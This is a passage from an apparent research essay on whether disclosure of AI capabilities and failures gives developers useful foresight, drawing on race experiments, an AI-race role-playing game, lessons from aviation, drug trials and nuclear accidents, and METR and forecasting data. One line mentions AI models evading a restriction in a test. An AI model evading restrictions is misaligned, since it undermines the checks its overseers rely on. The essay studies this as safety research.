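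After every round, each player could see both players' latest choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. All the pairs therefore raced under what the race models call public information, and the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful if they had not known their rival's position. Hiding a rival's moves could make players more careful, because they wouldn't see Unsafe choices to retaliate against, or less careful, because they wouldn't see Safe choices to reciprocate. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring as remedies, and leave testing them to future experiments.

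The experiment provides more evidence about the last of the four steps from disclosure to action, in which a better forecast leads to a different decision. These players needed no forecast, because they knew the exact risk from the rules and saw it updated on the screen after every round. Yet the players who faced a 90% risk were no more careful than those who faced 60%. Part of the reason may be that a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe every time gains little from staying Safe. But at 90%, a better reply to such a rival was to choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. That player would finish half a step behind, escape the setback because only winners faced it, and earn 16.6 points on average instead of 6.8. Players who used the information fully would therefore have behaved differently at the two levels of risk.

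AI companies have more time to study a danger and far more at stake than these players, so they might respond to it more. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on outsiders. The race was also unusually decisive, since half a step was enough to win the whole prize. In earlier contest experiments, according to Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got most of the reward. The size of the effect varied with the rules, people's relative standing and whether they had won before.

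### Sharing code during a contest

A different experiment did change what competitors could see of each other, though this was their code rather than their capabilities. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems for clients. The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that would annotate a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The platform scored each attempt automatically.

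The 733 members who signed up were randomly assigned to three groups of similar skill. In the open group, everyone could read the code of every submission as soon as it arrived. In the closed group, the code stayed hidden until the contest was over, but members could still see one another's scores and ranks, so people in both groups knew who was ahead. The third group worked under closed rules for the first week and open rules for the second, as a check on the other results.

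People in the open group did less work. Only 33 of them submitted anything, and they made 99 submissions, an average of three each. In the closed group, 46 people made 319 submissions, or about seven each. (The article gives an average of 3.9 for the open group, which does not match its own totals.) In a survey with a 60% response rate, active members reported working an average of 10 hours in the open group and 14 in the closed group.

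The open group nevertheless produced the best programs. Its top final score was 100 out of 100, while the closed group's was 71. A contestant needed 94 points to be in the top tenth of the open group, but only 47 in the closed group. The typical contestant did no better in the open group, where the median score was 11, compared with 13 in the closed group. Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 had read other people's code, and they had looked at 34 submissions each on average. An earlier working paper on the same contest, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, attributes the better scores to people putting in less effort but concentrating it on the approaches that performed best.

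This concentration came with less variety. Three experts classified every program by which of ten basic techniques it combined. They found 27 different combinations in the closed group and 19 in the open one. Some of this gap reflects the open group's smaller number of submissions. Per submission, the open group tried more than twice as many combinations, although new ones would have become harder to find over the closed group's 319 submissions. The scores also suggest that people in the open group converged. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, scores in that group rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum, while those in the closed group were less stable.

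If AI developers converged in the same way, they might discover fewer dangers. For example, suppose five ways of training a model all carry the same hidden danger, which is easy to notice in only one of them. If ten developers each pick a method at random, the chance that at least one picks the revealing method is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If one developer picks at random and the other nine copy it, the chance is only 20%. Any flaw peculiar to the copied method would also affect all ten developers at once.

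But ten developers who study the same code may also find flaws its author overlooked. Boudreau and Lakhani measured speed and accuracy, so their results can't show which effect is larger when developers are looking for dangers. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that sharing work in progress is likely to be more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that waiting until the end may be better when they don't, because more people will try something new. If that applies to AI safety, developers should share established protections early, while groups looking for a way to control much more capable systems might do better to work separately for a time. Those groups would lose the outside correction that Bostrom considered valuable, so the advice is far from conclusive.

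The contest bears more directly on openness about science and code. People who could read the leaders' work reached very high scores with less effort, which fits Bostrom's concern that shared code helps followers catch up. The drop in effort is harder to interpret because the prizes differed too. The best program earned $500 each week in the closed group but $250 in the open group, because half the open group's prize money went to people whose code the winners had used. Contestants in the open group may have worked less because others could copy them, or because there was less to win.

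There was also only one open group and one closed group. Members of the open group built on one another's code, so one very good early submission could have raised many later scores, and a second open group might not have had one. Boudreau and Lakhani accepted this limitation so that the groups would be large enough to show who would choose to take part. They report that results from the group that changed rules halfway support their main findings. They warn that openness might not produce better solutions in other settings, and expect only the trade-off between effort and reuse to carry over. Nobody could gain by skipping a safety test, so the contest doesn't show how sharing code affects caution.

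### Intelligence Rising

Competitors could not lie about their actions in either experiment, but players frequently did in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed while running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

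A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams represented the governments of the United States and China, and two represented technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its AI research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. It could keep either decision secret, in which case the facilitator worked out the result in private. Research advanced through four levels, ending with AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, a dice roll determined whether it was safe.

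In the simulation games, most teams' private actions contradicted their public statements. One company, for example, signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then secretly continued its own research. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity did not. Companies also spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves.

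Teams misjudged their rivals largely because of theft. Research theft was among the most common events in the games and usually happened in secret. Victims often learned only near the end that a rival had taken their work and that their effort might have been wasted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that building up armed forces sometimes caused less instability than building up cyberattack capabilities. They suggest this may be because everyone can see an army grow, whereas a team could develop cyber capabilities unobserved. This would fit the models in which prompt news about a rival makes restraint less risky.

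Yet when all research was public, companies still almost always tried to advance as fast as possible. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. It might have learned how close the leader was through espionage or from published research, so openness could show teams whom to attack. Secrecy, however, let teams break agreements without being caught.

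The games also offer some evidence on whether people act on a danger they understand. Many of the players knew a great deal about the risks of AI, and in almost every game at least one team advocated for safety. In nearly all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some teams did pause development earlier, before the most advanced systems were within reach, and those games often ended better. Foresight may therefore change more decisions if developers have it well before they are close to building such systems. But the players also faced a deadline that a real company would not. They knew that the session was about to end, and a team that waited on the final turn might never get to deploy anything.

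Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that rules requiring transparency, even if only to government officials, could play a critical role, because people who rely on public information probably have a flawed picture of AI development. They also think governments need their own technical staff to interpret what companies tell them. The games did not compare teams with and without either arrangement.

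The records behind these observations are thin. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and prepared client reports for about a quarter of the games. For the rest they relied on memory. A colleague who had not run any of the games then led a session in which the three facilitators grouped their recollections into themes. The facilitators had regularly exchanged lessons over the period when they ran the games, so their accounts were not independent. The paper mostly reports that something happened "often" or "usually" without giving a count.

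The facilitators had also helped to design the game, and they decided on the spot what happened when a team tried something the rules did not cover. Some of the patterns follow from the design. For example, the rules let companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and asking each party in private whether it would honour an agreement encouraged it to cheat. One purpose of the game was to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and that aim could have influenced how the facilitators told the story and what they remembered of it.

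In some ways, the players resembled AI developers more than the Prolific volunteers did. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four groups came from AI companies. But most players were young, well educated, and from Europe and North America, and the facilitators had reached many of them through networks concerned with AI risk. British students playing the Chinese government, for example, may not act much like the real government.

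As with real projects, secrecy in the games may have been a result of conflict rather than its cause, because the teams chose when to be secretive. In a controlled version, the organisers would ban secret research in half of the games, chosen at random, and count how many teams in each half deployed advanced AI before completing the safety research. With 43 games, that comparison could reliably detect only a large difference.

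## Evidence from other technologies

Rocket builders, airlines, drug companies and nuclear plants have had failures to learn from, and other organisations hear about many of them. Vicarious learning is the improvement an organisation makes from the experience of others. If openness gives developers useful foresight, organisations in these industries should avoid repeating each other's failures once they become known.

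### Learning from one's own failures

Organisations appear to learn from their own failures, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared the outcomes of orbital launches worldwide between 1957 and 2004 with the number of previous successes and failures each organisation had had. An organisation with more past failures was more likely to succeed on its next launch, and it gained more from a failure than from a success. The lessons of failure also lasted longer, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010).

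People may learn more from large failures than from small ones because they investigate the large ones. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam struck the wing of Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that within months investigators had reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews.

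But the statistical method behind the launch study can find learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the method on invented data, in which each of 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so no learning occurs. In one such series, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant.

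The reason becomes clear if the random series is cut after every failure. Each piece is then a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest. The method therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, the method has to attribute an offsetting decrease to past failures. The paper lists the launch study among those that use this method but doesn't reanalyse the launch data, so Madsen and Desai's conclusion could still be right. For liver transplants, the paper examines the few operations that follow each failure and finds no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failures.

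Even a sound version of the launch result would mainly concern an organisation's own record, as does the best-known research on airlines. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents from 1983 to 1997. They used regression to relate each airline's yearly rate of these events to its own events over the previous three years, controlling for its size, age, profits and other characteristics.

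The variety of causes behind an airline's past events mattered much more than the number of events. One more event in the previous year was associated with only about 1% fewer events per departure. Airlines whose past events had causes one standard deviation more varied than average had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The average was 4.1.

Haunschild and Sullivan think that accidents with varied causes make an airline look beyond the pilot's mistake. An executive told them of two accidents within a year at one airline. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline realised that the pilot and the mechanics had both been hurrying to keep to the timetable. But the statistical result has another possible explanation. An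 airline without any persistent weakness would also tend to have accidents with varied causes, and it might have fewer accidents in later years without learning anything.

The study provides less evidence of learning from others than its summary suggests. It measures "industry experience" by the total miles that all airlines had flown, and doesn't count accidents at other airlines. As this total grew, accident rates fell at airlines that flew many types of plane, but not at those with simpler fleets. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that better technology and new regulations could have contributed to the fall. All the airlines also had access to the same official accident reports, so the study had no comparison group without them.

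An airline may not act on a warning it has access to, even if the warning is about an aircraft it flies. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflectors in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

Drug development offers better evidence on learning from others' experience, because companies announce many of their failures and researchers can see what rivals do next. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, where a project is one drug aimed at one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He compared projects soon after news of a rival's failure with projects of similar age, aimed at the same disease, without such recent news.

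A drug company was about twice as likely to end a project in the six months after a rival abandoned a drug that worked in the same way against the same disease. In an average quarter, companies ended 1.2% of projects, so doubling would raise this to about 2.5%. If the rival's drug worked in the same way but treated a different disease, the increase was only 17%. The failure of a drug that worked in a different way had no clear effect on average. When there were few competitors, however, it made companies more likely to continue, presumably because they expected a larger share of the market.

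Drug companies don't have to publish their detailed findings, so rivals often respond to little more than the news that a certain kind of drug has failed. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a skin cancer trial of a drug that acted on the same enzyme, and said that Incyte's failure had influenced its decision. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of a similar drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

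The main threat to Krieger's conclusion is that similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. He therefore repeated the analysis with only young projects, including some no more than 18 months into phase II. A typical trial took more than two years, so most of these companies wouldn't yet have had results of their own. The effect was about the same size. There was also no clear rise in terminations before the rival's announcement. The results hardly changed when Krieger counted stalled projects as already terminated, which suggests that companies weren't just using the announcement as an excuse to close them.

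The total effect was modest. Krieger roughly estimates that companies would have terminated about 5% fewer projects if they had learned nothing from rivals using the same technology. The extra and earlier terminations freed more than $2 billion for other research. He can't tell whether they were wise, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. Rivals' phase II failures had no effect on whether companies terminated more advanced projects, which fits his view that a company pays less attention to rivals once its own tests have removed much of the uncertainty.

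This is still the clearest evidence that disclosing a failure changes what competitors do. But companies have little reason to pursue a drug that doesn't work, whereas a dangerous AI system can still be profitable, so AI developers may respond less readily to news of a danger.

Krieger also found that projects with many rivals using the same technology were more likely to end at any given time, which suggests that companies had started riskier projects because they expected to learn from other companies. He warns that learning from one another may lead companies to crowd into the same lines of research and leave others unexplored.

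### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

In 1975 an accident damaged a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power plant. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and boiling water to carry away heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so in some conditions the reaction speeds up as water turns to steam. The faster reaction produces more heat, which boils more water. In retrospect, the accident showed that this feedback in one part of the reactor could cause serious damage.

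Chernobyl had the same type of reactor as the Leningrad plant but belonged to a different ministry. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), Chernobyl's staff didn't know what had happened in the Leningrad accident or why, because the organisations running the plants didn't exchange the information. Decades later, the details of the Leningrad accident were still classified, according to Digges's *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant*.

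Staff at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, discovered a second flaw in 1983. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons. In an RBMK, each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

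This time, the chief design engineer told other plants of the danger and promised to correct the control rods, but he made no changes. The plants also did not adopt the limits he recommended on raising the rods. The IAEA reports a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, where operators had raised almost all the rods during a test. Lowering them again probably helped to cause the surge that destroyed the reactor.

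Secrecy therefore explains only part of the disaster. The people who needed the Leningrad warning didn't receive it, but they did receive the Ignalina warning and nobody acted on it. Staff might have been more careful if they had known about both accidents, but the plant was also under pressure to produce electricity, and the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist that pressure. The IAEA adds that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, even though the United States had investigated that accident publicly.

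Secrecy also delayed learning after the Chernobyl disaster. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and didn't mention the flaw in the control rods. The international advisory group that wrote the first report for the IAEA found their account plausible. But some analysts elsewhere could not reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures and suggested that the rods had contributed to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The advisory group's 1992 report withdrew several accusations against the operators and emphasized the reactor's design more. Outsiders had found a safety problem that the designers had not disclosed to them, much as Bostrom hoped outsiders would do for AI. They could do so only because they had detailed technical data to check.

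### American reactors after Three Mile Island

A failure similar to the one at Leningrad happened in the United States. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, but they found the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could expose the reactor's fuel. The company did not pass this warning on to the other plants that used its reactors. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

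The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects reports of unusual events from every American plant, selects the significant ones, works out their causes and sends recommendations to all its members. Its inspectors then check whether each plant has acted on them. INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants from the public, but utility executives learn how their plants compare with others. Other utilities therefore press a badly run plant to improve, because an accident there would hurt them too.

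American reactors became more reliable over the next two decades. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. The economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found in 1996 that the risk of unplanned shutdowns had fallen after the accident. No American power reactor has melted down since the accident. About 100 reactors have run over those 47 years, so a risk of one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years would have led to four or five meltdowns. The actual risk was probably lower.

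We can't tell how much of this improvement came from sharing information. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and plants redesigned their control rooms and trained operators better. Every plant took part in the exchange, so we can't compare them with similar plants that didn't. Utilities also earn more when their plants run reliably, so they would have had a reason to improve anyway.

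The Davis-Besse nuclear plant later provided a more specific test. In 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through a reactor lid at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The regulator asked plants with similar lids to inspect them by the end of the year, but the owner of Davis-Besse got permission to run its reactor until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel down to a thin inner lining. The warning from Oconee led them to the damage before the lining burst, though they might have found it earlier if shutting down the reactor had not cost the owner money.

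### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In nuclear physics, open publication warned scientists of a danger and also helped to start a race. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, published evidence in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process that physicists soon named fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared a German bomb and asked colleagues abroad not to publish their measurements of these neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April they reported in the journal *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons on average. (The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction.)

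Several governments learned of the possibility as a result. Two days after the article appeared, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in existence. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson read the French results and urged the government to secure a supply of uranium. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It described the research in France and America and warned that a bomb might be possible. In the Soviet Union, the scientist Vladimir Vernadsky learned of American work from a newspaper article his son sent from the United States, and the Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in 1940.

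The articles gave governments the kind of foresight Bostrom describes, several years before anyone could build a bomb. But each government foresaw that an enemy might build one first, and the obvious protection was to build its own. An early warning could hardly make such a race safer unless the rivals were willing to negotiate, and by September 1939 several of them were at war. The warning was also misleading about Germany, whose programme never came close to producing a weapon.

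Szilard had more success keeping results about graphite secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. In early 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University found that graphite would work if it was pure enough. Fermi disliked secrecy, but Szilard and George Pegram, a senior physicist there, persuaded him not to publish the result. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one factory in occupied Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed. Fermi's team used graphite to achieve the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, while the German scientists never achieved one.

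If Fermi had published, German scientists would have had good reason to doubt Bothe's result, but this might not have changed the outcome. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities might be to blame and told the army, but officials seem to have decided that making pure enough graphite would cost too much. In 1942 the army also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. The secrecy probably helped to keep Germany on a slower route, but the limited German effort might have failed on the faster one too.

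The secrecy was also evidence that a bomb project existed. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in an American journal that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. They expected other scientists to respond, but heard nothing. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found almost nothing new on fission, and the field's leading physicists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

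Flyorov's inference was correct, although his letter may not have been decisive. Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941, and the government ordered scientists to resume uranium research in September 1942. But Flyorov discovered that something was happening without help from spies. Rivals may not notice when a scientist withholds a single measurement, as Fermi did, but they can infer that a subject has become important when a whole field that had published freely stops publishing.

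### When learning from others works

Warnings are more useful when failures are frequent. Airlines and drug companies have enough failures to notice patterns, whereas the operators of Soviet reactors had only a few accidents to interpret. The Leningrad accident was an early version of the one at Chernobyl, but most people recognized this only after Chernobyl. AI developers often see minor failures, such as a model inventing facts or evading a restriction in a test. They have no record of catastrophes caused by highly capable AI, so they can't yet tell which minor failures are early versions of a major one.

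Warnings also spread more easily between similar designs. Drug companies responded much more strongly when a failed drug resembled their own in both its mechanism and the disease it treated. Most leading language models are large neural networks that developers train in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one may well appear in another. But while a drug company can usually find out how a rival's drug was supposed to work, AI companies keep many details of their training secret. A developer that hears of a rival's failure may therefore be unable to judge whether its own model is at risk.

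For other developers to learn from a failure, someone has to find out why it happened. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, and airlines can then look for causes beyond pilot error. AI has no independent investigator with comparable powers. AI developers also often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, a technical difficulty that reactor engineers did not face. They may be able to train the behaviour away without finding its cause, which would leave other developers with little to learn.

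Organisations share failures more readily when their rivals have little to gain. In 1980 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a utility that reported a faulty valve to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) didn't lose customers to the plants it warned. AI companies do compete for customers, so their position is most like the utilities' when an accident at one company would hurt them all. If they reported through a confidential exchange like INPO's, reporting could do them less commercial harm, but outsiders would be less able to check what companies did with the information.

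Even under favourable conditions, a warning may not lead to action. The plants that received Ignalina's warning had nearly identical reactors and did not compete for customers, and engineers had already identified the flaw in the rods. The plants still ran with the same rods for three years because no regulator could force the designer to replace them. INPO's inspectors return to American plants to check whether managers have followed its recommendations, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to do about a rival's warning.

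## What published AI capabilities did for forecasts and for rivals

AI developers usually publish test results with a new model, so forecasters have years of data. If openness about capabilities gives foresight, forecasters should have predicted later results fairly well, especially those for dangerous capabilities. The published results may also have helped rivals or pushed them to move faster. The clearest case to examine is the period after OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024.

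### METR's time horizon

The best-known public measure of progress is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. METR times skilled people as they complete tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve for each model relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

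Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours and 80% of those that take three hours. The curve through those two points gives it a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 36% chance of completing a 32-hour task. Because the model fails half of the 16-hour tasks, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean it can replace a person for two working days.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon would have to double 3.4 times to go from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, which would give anyone planning safeguards about 14 months at the faster pace or two years at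 the slower one.

METR tests different companies' models on the same tasks, so a developer can compare its models with its rivals'. OpenAI's perplexity scores don't reliably allow this comparison. METR's time horizon may therefore give developers better foresight, but it also shows them which companies are behind.

By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took people eight hours or longer. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Once a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a small number of long ones, so a few lucky successes can change the estimate a great deal.

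On 20 November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

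The pace of progress is easier to measure than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would move a forecast by about five months. METR had made a similar point in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), where one rough correction lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

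A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. None of these figures directly measures danger, since a model with a long horizon in software may or may not be able to help someone make a weapon.

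### How forecasts compared with outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

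The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15, so the experts had expected a model to solve about two, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, no model had solved more than one, but the best four models had together solved three different problems.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

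The experts' forecast implies one doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, the pace in METR's original paper. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The faster recent trend was public, so a lack of published results doesn't explain the experts' caution, though they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

Experts had made the same kind of mistake before. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well language models would do on three future tests of their abilities. AI experts put the probability of the results that models actually achieved at 21% for mathematics, 25% for general knowledge and 44% for reading comprehension. Superforecasters put it at 9%, 7% and 20%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

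*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with what had happened, and found that progress on the quantities it had forecast was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The review also acknowledges an error in the graph of time horizons that the project had shared. Actual horizons grew at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace that the project's model should have produced.

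*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a later grading, raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. It dropped several older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and this may explain some of the increase.

These groups had access to much the same published results, yet one forecast too little progress and the other too much. Much of the difference must come from their assumptions about how trends would continue. More disclosure of the same kind would probably not have brought their forecasts closer together.

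A larger survey came closer. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Value near the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
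| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was in cybersecurity, the benchmark most directly tied to a danger. Some respondents had expected companies to be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny. Anyone forecasting a published score has to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

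Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk from medium to high, which it did. One outcome doesn't prove that 30% was too low, but Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that they had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. They did better on OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and for a model's ability to act on its own, where they thought an increase more likely than not. Published scores in coding and mathematics evidently gave them little basis for predicting help with biological weapons.

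Forecasts can also fail because the public evidence is about something other than what is being forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to train AI. She expected an improvement of 30% a year, but the actual figure was 200%, according to a retrospective that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She had relied mainly on one published study of an image-recognition task that was already fairly easy, and algorithms for the most advanced AI improved much faster.

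Benchmarks may now be misleading in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI's work inside their companies. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam could make this comparison only because the two companies had released internal data, and he used little from Anthropic because it had published less detail.

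The most direct way to test whether more openness would improve foresight would be to ask developers' staff, who see unpublished results, and informed outsiders the same questions, and score both groups' answers. No published study appears to have done this. Comparisons between experts and superforecasters don't replace it, because most of the experts also rely on public information. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of their panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders may know more, but they may also gain from making their technology sound powerful, and most of their warnings can't be checked yet because they are about future years.

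Leopold Aschenbrenner had inside knowledge from working at OpenAI, but he still misjudged rivals. In 2024, he predicted that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades that prediction as wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

### What companies leave out

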